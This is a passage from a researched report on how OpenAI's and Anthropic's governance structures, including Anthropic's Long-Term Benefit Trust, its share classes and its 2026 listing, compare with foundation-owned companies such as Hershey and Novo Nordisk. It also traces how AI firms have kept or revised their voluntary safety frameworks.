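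In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no annual report on OpenAI's mission, but the first was not yet due. There is no clear sign that OpenAI has published one since, although the agreements are now more than 13 months old. If it hasn't, it has missed the deadline on the most natural reading of the agreements. Its lawyers might answer that the agreements give no date for the first report and that one before the end of 2026 would be enough.

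The report would be the obvious place for OpenAI to answer several open questions. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to state when and why the committee delayed a model, what staff the committee has, and what managers told it before the July incident. It has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to choose directors and the committee's contractual powers will survive a stock market listing. But the agreements set few requirements for the report's contents, so OpenAI could publish a promotional account of its products instead.

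California announced in September 2026 that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. The *Report Card* mentioned no result in late October, and the state does not appear to have published any findings since. It is unclear whether the state's lawyers are examining OpenAI's compliance with the agreements or possible breaches of other laws. An inquiry under the agreements could force OpenAI to disclose what the committee knew, while one under consumer law might end in a fine without examining the committee's role.

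Other authorities are relying on laws that apply to any company. On 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and warned that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena that defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and its board members, so it could cover documents about what the directors knew. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has no charitable parent or restructuring agreements, so this kind of scrutiny did not depend on OpenAI's unusual structure.

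## What can Anthropic's trust do, and what can its founders and investors do?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main formal safeguard for the public. The company has no parent charity and no agreement with a state attorney general. The trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors but have no authority to run the company. Since the listing in November 2026, Anthropic's seven founders have controlled almost every other shareholder vote.

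### Why the trust exists and who sits on it

In 2023 Anthropic presented the trust as a way to protect people who have no dealings with the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over their terms. But if someone used an AI model to attack a power grid, the people left without electricity would have had no chance to bargain with the model's maker. The directors of a public benefit corporation may take such people into account, but shareholders can still elect, remove and sue those directors. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a shareholder with no stake in the company's profits and gave it the power to elect and remove directors.

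Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Morley and colleagues report that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone, and Zinner reports that they must also notify a board committee. On these accounts, the company can argue against a candidate but can't veto one. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the work, but they also let three trustees drop a colleague they find too outspoken. Kevin Frazier, a scholar of AI and law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

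Trustees aren't allowed to hold Anthropic's stock directly, so they don't get richer when a launch raises the share price. Anthropic didn't mention their pay in its 2023 announcement. Even a fixed fee could make a trustee reluctant to upset the colleagues who decide on reappointment, though it would be a much weaker incentive than shares.

Trustees can also ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Morley and colleagues write that the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work that would cost far more than it was worth to the trust.

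### From one director to a majority

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

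The trust's first appointee, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

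That majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps left on 22 May. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, noted in an online discussion that the board then had six members, three of them trust appointees. The trust still had the legal right to four seats, but its appointees could no longer outvote the other directors. Kingston also came to think that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as one of the four appointees. If so, the trust's majority had included one of the managers the board supervises.

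### Who could delay a model?

Suppose again that a new model fails a safety test, that adding safeguards would take two months, and that a competitor plans to launch in three weeks. The trustees want to wait, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to launch.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the decision starts with management. A staff group called the Frontier Red Team first examines how the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the launch can go ahead. The trustees should know about the failed test by then, because the company reportedly sends them reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it.

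Whether the trustees can block the launch depends on how management justifies it. If management relies heavily on the claim that the model adds little danger because competitors' models pose the same risks, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, the company's written assessment. Amodei would be tempted to use that argument here, since a rival is about to launch. If he did, the trustees could refuse approval, and the policy would not allow the launch.

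Amodei could avoid this by arguing that the existing safeguards are good enough, since that would not require the trust's approval. Anthropic also wrote the policy and can revise it, whereas the trust's power to elect directors is in the company's charter. The company consults the trustees about changes to the policy, so they would at least hear of an attempt to remove their veto.

Without that veto, the trustees can only advise. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They could ask the four directors they elect for a delay, but they can't give those directors orders, and the directors must use their own judgement about what is best for the company. If all four agreed, they could order the delay themselves and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei.

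If the directors sided with Amodei, the trustees could remove them and appoint others, but this is a slow way to stop a launch three weeks away. It may also leave the trustees one vote short of a majority, because both Zinner and Sharma mention an additional approval requirement for one of the four seats. If that requirement lets someone else block the trust's candidate, the trustees can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats by themselves. The threat of removal may be more useful than removal, since a director who wants to stay on the board has a reason to listen when the trustees first call.

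A delay could still fail under pressure from staff and suppliers, as the OpenAI board's decision did in 2023. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers set out when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not mean any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

Anthropic could afford to delay a launch by 90 days. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief what such a delay would cost. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due within a year, or roughly $17 billion for 90 days. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could pay those bills even with no revenue, and it could still sell its other models during the delay. The greater loss would be customers who switched to a competitor and did not come back.

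### The founders, employees and shareholders

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Three of them carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
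| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Issuing more stock does not dilute their Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a founder could give away 98% of their other shares, more than the 80% they have pledged, and still help decide how the Class F shares are voted.

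Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares, nearly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic has about 13.1 billion shares, and at least 28% of them, held by Amazon and Google, carry no general vote. The founders therefore have at least 18% of the Class A votes, which adds about 9% of the general vote to their 50.1%. They now control roughly 59% or more of the general vote, though this will fall towards 50.1% as they give shares away.

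Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. Their votes matter mainly when no majority of the founders can agree on how to vote the Class F shares. The Class F votes then follow the split among Class A holders, so if 60% of Class A votes backed a proposal, 60% of Class F votes would too.

The employees' share class is a newer idea. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. They would give staff a formal vote on those issues, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave in 2023. Nothing in the prospectus's summary suggests that the issues include releases.

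The founders' control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds Class F. Five of the seven would have to leave for this to happen. Class A holders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until then and the trust to run it afterwards.

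### Who can change or end the trust

The trust's power does not expire, but shareholders can change it. Under the rules that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trustees and shareholders can amend the arrangement together. The trustees and directors could also amend it, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. This limit kept trustees from expanding their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.

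A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic and its lawyers designed this as a failsafe, and the required majority grows as the trust gains power. Neither of their 2023 accounts gives a percentage.

The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focused on this failsafe and argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. Anthropic had defended the failsafe by saying that the trust was an experiment and that few people get such a design right the first time.

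Fried and Reiter, the critics of OpenAI's old board, think Anthropic has the better model because of the failsafe, which lets a supermajority of investors terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026). They see unaccountable trustees ruining a company as the greater danger, while the essay's greater concern is that investors could remove the trustees as soon as safety becomes expensive.

The listing has made outside investors less of a threat to the trust. If the supermajority is a share of the general vote, they can't reach it without the founders. The founders hold 59% of the vote, so they would need other shareholders' votes too. They would need less than a fifth of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, or nearly two-thirds of them to reach 85%. These thresholds are illustrative, and the actual rule may count each class separately.

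Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust depends on employees to protect it in a serious dispute with the founders. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but they also own shares and work for the founders. At OpenAI, more than 90% of employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

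The trust may be most at risk after the founders have gone. Class A holders would then control the general vote, and if a supermajority of shareholders could still end the trust, public investors would be able to end it, which the founders' share now prevents.

Shareholders who think the trustees are neglecting their duties also find it hard to sue. Sharma reports that an outside investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing to enforce the trust, and must stay above 10% until the case ends. At the offering price, that could take as much as $78 billion of Class A shares. Nobody who first bought in the public offering can qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can sue without meeting this threshold, but the trust is most likely to have to restrain the company and the founders' company.

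### What investors accepted

The offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83, including 147 million under the underwriters' option to buy extra stock, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The main terms did not change between October and the final prospectus, which gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote and the trust four of the seven seats.

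Anthropic had changed the terms shortly before it filed. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. In 2023 it had created a board seat for investors to fill, so that someone would represent their views. The founders' share of the vote now decides every seat that the trust doesn't fill. The new terms therefore moved power from investors to the founders and left the trust's majority in place.

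Investors accepted all this and paid more than the range Anthropic first proposed. That is some evidence against Tallarita's prediction that a company bound to its mission will raise less money than its rivals. But the buyers may have expected the trust to cost them very little, and they are used to having few votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

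Anthropic also never limited what investors could earn. OpenAI's investors pushed to end the profit cap but accepted a nonprofit that appoints every director. In both cases, investors seem to have cared more about their returns than about who elects the board. Their tolerance of Anthropic's trust will face a harder test if the trust delays a profitable model and the share price falls.

### What the trust has done so far

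The trust's clearest achievement is putting directors on the board. Critics thought it took too long, since it could elect a director in 2023 but Kreps did not join until May 2024. Defenders replied that finding the right person justified a few extra months. The trust did gain its majority within the four years Anthropic had promised.

Critics also objected that Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret. On 22 October 2026, a *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement publicly four days later. The listing probably prompted the filing more than the criticism did, since American securities rules require companies going public to file important contracts. Kingston had predicted months earlier that an offering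 would force Anthropic to disclose a lot about the trust.

The trustees' backgrounds have changed as well. The first five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Both have left the trust. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

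Shah explained why the trust looks beyond AI research for trustees when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became one. The trust needed leaders who understood AI's effect on competition between nations, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement. Cuéllar is no longer a trustee, but the argument still has some merit. The current trustees may be well suited to deciding which governments should get a model that is good at cyberattacks. In a dispute over a failed safety test, however, they would need someone else to tell them whether the test was sound, and most of the experts work for management. The trustees' backgrounds also don't show how much they worry about AI. Bernanke, for example, endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

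Anthropic does not publish the trustees' advice on its safety framework, so outsiders can't tell what they objected to or whether the company listened. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) reviews the company's own work towards five goals for the world, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely. Progress towards these goals also depends on governments and competitors, so it would reveal little about the trust's influence.

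There seems to be no public account of a decision that Anthropic made differently because of the trust. This is only weak evidence that the trust has no effect, because Anthropic said at the start that it did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary business, and directors may act more cautiously because they know who appointed them. But the public record would look much the same if the trust had no influence. The clearest evidence of influence would be a Risk Report that the trustees refused to approve or sent back for changes, and none is publicly known.

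## What happened in other industries when foundations or trusts controlled companies?

Anthropic's trust is too new to have much of a record, but foundations in other industries have controlled companies for generations. These companies tend to last longer than others and earn about as much. There is much less evidence that they behave better. When mission and money conflicted at Hershey, Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk, the outcome depended more on who had the votes and who could sue than on the stated mission.

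### Companies that last

Most of the research comes from Denmark, where entrepreneurs often give their shares permanently to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit without owners that controls a business. The foundation's board, which usually chooses its own successors, votes the shares and spends the dividends on causes such as research and education. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) estimates that these companies provide 5% of Danish employment and do half of the country's research and development.

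*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. Foundation-owned firms are much bigger on average, so the paper also compared them with large firms and with family firms.

| Outcome | Foundation-owned firms compared with all others |
|---|---|
| Survival past the age of 40 | 30%, against 10% |
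| Executives leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per firm, for a given number of executives |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 11 percentage points higher |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.01 higher |

Foundations were patient with managers mainly while the company made money. After a year of losses, more executives left foundation-owned firms than family firms, although the data don't show whether they resigned or were dismissed.

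The survival figures overstate the benefit of foundation ownership because founders often set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company. A company that fails in its tenth year never becomes foundation-owned, so foundation-owned companies would show very few early failures even if foundations had no effect. A fairer comparison includes only firms that reached age 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned firms in that group survived to 60, compared with 20% of the others.

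Even that gap may be due more to which founders choose foundations than to the foundations themselves. A founder whose company is steady and can pay for its own growth has more reason to choose a foundation than one whose company needs rescuing. Thomsen and colleagues think such selection is very likely. A better test is to follow companies that switch to foundation ownership. Thomsen describes a difference-in-differences study he did with Johan Kuhn, which matched these companies with similar ones that did not switch. The two groups' later performance was statistically indistinguishable. Few companies switch, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the result suggests that foundation-owned companies had some of their strengths before the foundation took over.

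The evidence on research spending is also weaker than Denmark's national totals suggest. The 2018 study recorded only whether a firm reported any research costs. On an investment index that included this measure, foundation-owned firms scored higher than firms in general, about the same as family firms, and lower than other large firms.

Most studies find that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, or slightly more so. In Denmark, large foundation-owned firms earned more on their assets than other large firms, while small ones earned less than other small firms. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) compared listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020, matching them by industry and size. Return on assets averaged 10% in the control group and was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher under foundations. Founders may have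 given foundations the companies they expected to do best, but Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could have foreseen profits so far ahead. That is a fair point, but companies that had failed by 2001, or whose foundations had sold their stakes, were never in the sample.

These results count against the theory that a company needs owners who profit personally to be well run, but the research's funding is a reason for some caution. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations had helped pay for the research behind the 2018 study, a fact the original article had left out. Foundations also helped fund the 2025 paper.

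### Do they behave better?

A company's long survival doesn't show that it treats people well. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), also by Schröder and Thomsen, is the closest thing to a systematic test of conduct. It compares companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Foundation-owned companies scored higher than matched firms and kept up their efforts during the financial crisis. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a gap of about eight percentage points. In Schröder and Thomsen's earlier draft, however, foundation-owned companies outscored only family firms and did about as well as investor-owned firms.

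ESG ratings also depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. A company can raise its score by adopting a policy that its staff ignore, so the ratings are a poor guide to whether companies follow their own policies.

Treatment of staff is easier to measure, but the findings conflict. Danish foundation-owned firms pay well and dismiss people less often, according to Thomsen's review. In the 2025 international study, foundation-owned firms had lower labour costs per employee, perhaps because people accept less pay to work for a cause. The same study found that these firms cut fewer jobs in the financial crisis, though the estimate was imprecise.

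Research on public benefit corporations (PBCs) provides even less evidence about conduct. Most states that allow benefit corporations, which are similar to Delaware's PBC, require them to publish reports. In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked had complied. In 2021 the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon read the purposes in the charters of the most economically important PBCs and judged most of them too vague to restrain anyone. Solomon, Michael Dorff and James Hicks studied early investments in PBCs and found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to fund them, which might mean that investors value the mission or expect it to cost them little.

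None of the three studies compares a company's conduct before and after it became a PBC. A researcher could do so by tracking safety violations or pollution fines at companies that converted and at similar companies that did not. The two main AI cases would not help much, because Anthropic has been a PBC from the start and OpenAI's business became one in 2025 after years under a formally stricter structure.

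### Hershey: an attorney general stops a sale

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, gave his shares to a trust that pays for a boarding school for children in need. By 2002 the trust held about a third of the company's shares and more than three-quarters of the votes, and most of its wealth was in that one stock. In July its trustees decided to sell its shares. The sale was prudent for the school, since a bad decade for chocolate could have cut its income, but it put factories and jobs at risk in the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania.

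The trustees had enough votes to sell the company. Workers, residents and former pupils protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, petitioned the local court that supervises trusts. In September the court temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale. They then voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum maker. Pennsylvania soon passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the effect of a sale on the community.

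The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in a 2008 event study that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which about $850 million was the trust's loss. Hershey's shares rose by over 25% more than the market would predict when news of the sale came out, and fell by nearly 12% after the trustees abandoned it. The estimates don't include effects on workers. If a buyer had planned to save money by closing factories in Hershey, part of the shareholders' gain would have come from losses to the town.

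Fisher was supposed to protect the trust's charitable purpose of educating children, but he protected the town, where people could vote for him. California's attorney general, who supervises OpenAI's nonprofit, may one day similarly have to choose between the nonprofit's mission and jobs or tax revenue in the state. But the Hershey school could use cash from any source, whereas critics of OpenAI's restructuring argued that no amount of money could replace the nonprofit's control of the company.

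### Ben & Jerry's: directors with a mission and few powers

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an unusual limit on its control by agreeing that an independent board, which chose its own successors, would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

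Opponents organised boycotts, and several American states together sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 to $26 billion in market value over the following months. The decision probably explains only part of that loss. Unilever warned investors about rising costs in the same week, and its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after it bid for another company's consumer health business.

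In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent board by giving the local licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The board sued, but a federal judge refused to halt the deal and the two sides settled that December. Fried and Reiter cite this as a case of directors bringing about what they had tried to prevent, and criticised OpenAI's old board on the same grounds.

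The conflict continued after Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as a separate company, Magnum. The board had sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements, including planned criticism of President Trump, and of removing a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said he had resigned. Stempel (2026) reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth on 21 August 2026. Castel held that the 2000 merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge new rules on who can serve on the board and pursue $4.5 million in payments that they say Unilever owes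 under the 2022 settlement.

Money and board seats are still in dispute. *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the foundation warned in July that it might not be able to continue, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it. Three new independent directors joined in August, according to *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Anuradha Mittal, who lost her position as board chair in December 2025, is suing both companies for defamation. *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Magnum has accused her of abusive and discriminatory behaviour. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen says the question is "whether it will continue to take stands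 that not everybody agrees with".

The independent directors had authority over the mission, but Unilever owned the shares and controlled the money. Twenty-six years after the merger, the directors learned that they could not take most of their complaints to court. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are in a stronger position because both can choose directors of the company itself, and Anthropic's trustees can go to court.

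### Novo Nordisk: a foundation that can outvote everyone

Novo Nordisk is a Danish company that makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares but has 77% of the votes. The foundation's purposes are to give the company a stable base and to fund scientific and humanitarian work, and high profits help with both.

The foundation's health mission conflicted with the company's financial interests over drug prices. In 2024 a US Senate committee criticised the company for charging a list price of $969 a month for Ozempic, its diabetes drug, when the price in Germany was $59. The company answered that much of the American price goes to middlemen as rebates. The foundation could have used its votes to press for lower prices, but there is no public sign that it did. In November 2025, when it faced a strong competitor, the company agreed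 to cut some American prices in a deal with the Trump administration.

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to change the company's leadership. Eli Lilly had overtaken Novo Nordisk in weight-loss drugs, and Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half of their value. The company dismissed its chief executive and announced 9,000 job cuts. The foundation then asked to replace far more directors than the board wanted to. The board's chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company.

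No court or regulator decided the matter, and the directors who disagreed had no way to win a vote. Denmark's foundation regulator has to approve changes to a foundation's charter and can replace its board, but Thomsen notes that it can't intervene in business decisions.

OpenAI's board also had the legal power to remove its chief executive in 2023, but it agreed to reinstate him within five days. One difference is that Novo Nordisk's foundation was trying to restore sales, so employees and other shareholders had less reason to revolt. The Novo Nordisk case is good evidence that a foundation can remove a board quickly when profits are at stake, but it provides little evidence about whether one would do the same to make a company give up profits.

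Sørensen's double role also goes against a finding by Hansmann and Thomsen. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* found that companies did better economically when there was more distance between the foundation and the business, for example when different people sat on the two boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate board looks at the company more objectively, as an outside owner would. OpenAI's two boards also overlap heavily. The study measured economic performance, but a more distant board might judge safety more objectively too.

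### What carries over to AI firms

AI firms need far more outside money than most foundation-owned companies did. Thomsen and colleagues write that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their own growth, and that forcing it on other companies would be a problem. Anthropic, for example, could not pay for its computing contracts out of past profits.

Separating voting control from financial ownership solves part of this problem, as it does for the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and OpenAI. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (Buchanan and Kaya, 2024) found that listed foundation-owned companies borrow on better terms, so lenders do not seem to mind. Institutional investors in Denmark have refused in recent decades to buy new issues of shares with unequal votes, though Anthropic's investors accepted them. Special shares protect a foundation from being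 outvoted, but not from the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

Slower growth is a harder problem. Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, while other firms grew by 6.7%, which comes to 76% growth against 118% over the 12 years. A brewer can survive that gap, but an AI firm that falls behind may lose its customers and staff within a year or two. Someone who wants the industry to slow down might welcome a firm that grows more slowly, but only if its rivals do not take its place.

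Age also matters, because the foundations in these studies usually took over companies that had survived for decades, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust have governed very young ones. The Danish results are a warning, since small foundation-owned firms earned less than their peers. Both AI firms are now huge, so the results for large firms may fit them better, but nobody has studied companies that grew so large so quickly.

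Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership was associated with especially good financial results in the life sciences, where customers struggle to judge quality. Patients may trust a drug company more if its owner cannot keep the profits for personal gain. Businesses that buy AI models can't easily judge their safety either, so an owner with a public purpose might win an AI firm customers and make caution profitable.

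That mechanism works only for harm to people who can take their business elsewhere. A charitable foundation owns almost all of Bosch, the German engineering company, though a separate body holds most of the votes. Bosch supplied engine controls to carmakers that used them to cheat emissions tests, and in 2019 it paid a €90 million fine for inadequately supervising its staff. Most people who breathed the exhaust were neither Bosch's customers nor its owners. Bosch is one company, and carmakers with ordinary shareholders cheated too. But someone harmed by a cyberattack that used an AI model would be in much the same position. None of the studies of foundations measures how often harm to people who are neither customers nor owners occurs.

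## Do AI firms keep the safety promises and oversight arrangements that they adopt voluntarily?

AI firms' safety promises are supposed to protect people who neither own a firm nor buy from it, a group that studies of foundation-owned companies leave out. Since 2023 the leading firms have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and add safeguards before release. They have kept many of the less demanding promises but missed some deadlines and spending targets. Anthropic rewrote its most demanding promise before it came due. A firm can usually revise its promises without formally breaking them, because it wrote the rules.

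### From an evaluator's proposal to a legal duty

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies adopt if-then rules. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director, helped develop and pitch the idea. Under such a rule, a company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model gains that ability, the company must have certain safeguards ready before it releases the model or trains it further. Companies could sign without agreeing on when the danger would arrive, and a sceptic who thought it would never arrive had little to lose by signing.

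Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its policy, and it counts theirs as a success (Anthropic, 2026). Imitation probably played a part, but OpenAI and Google might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. METR was promoting the idea across the industry, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

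At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), so at least four of the sixteen had still not done so ten months after the deadline.

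Legislators then made the voluntary practice a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In Europe, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. These rules may be the most important effect of the 2023 proposal, since a firm can no longer simply withdraw its framework. But the Californian law lets firms decide most of what their frameworks contain, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

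An early dispute showed that whether a firm has kept its commitments can depend on how they are worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models highly capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

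Fining firms for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic have each separated the document they use for legal purposes from their fuller voluntary policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. But OpenAI designates only the newer document as its framework under Californian law. If it broke a promise that appears only in the older one, such as the firmer provision for outside testing, its lawyers could argue that the fines do not apply.

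### What the companies changed, and why

Both weaker and stronger promises appear among the main revisions.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests models every six months instead of every three | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion and requiring tests of fine-tuned models | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more insiders from the threats its security must withstand | Weaker |
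| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Splits its own plans from its advice to the industry and adds regular risk reports | Weaker on safeguards, stronger on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Adds a framework for Californian and European law | Easier to enforce, but covers less than the voluntary policy |

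OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). Adler was still glad that OpenAI had updated the document at all.

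OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy, but it has since signed the European code, which requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. A company can therefore remove a risk from its own policy and still have to address it under the law.

OpenAI's 2025 revision also allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that keeping stricter safeguards protects nobody once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. But if every firm adopts the same rule, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an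 appendix on commitments related to competitors.

#### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's record is the most detailed because the company logs changes to its safety policy. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests, saying this would prevent rushed work. That is a reasonable response to the delay, but it also means that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer.

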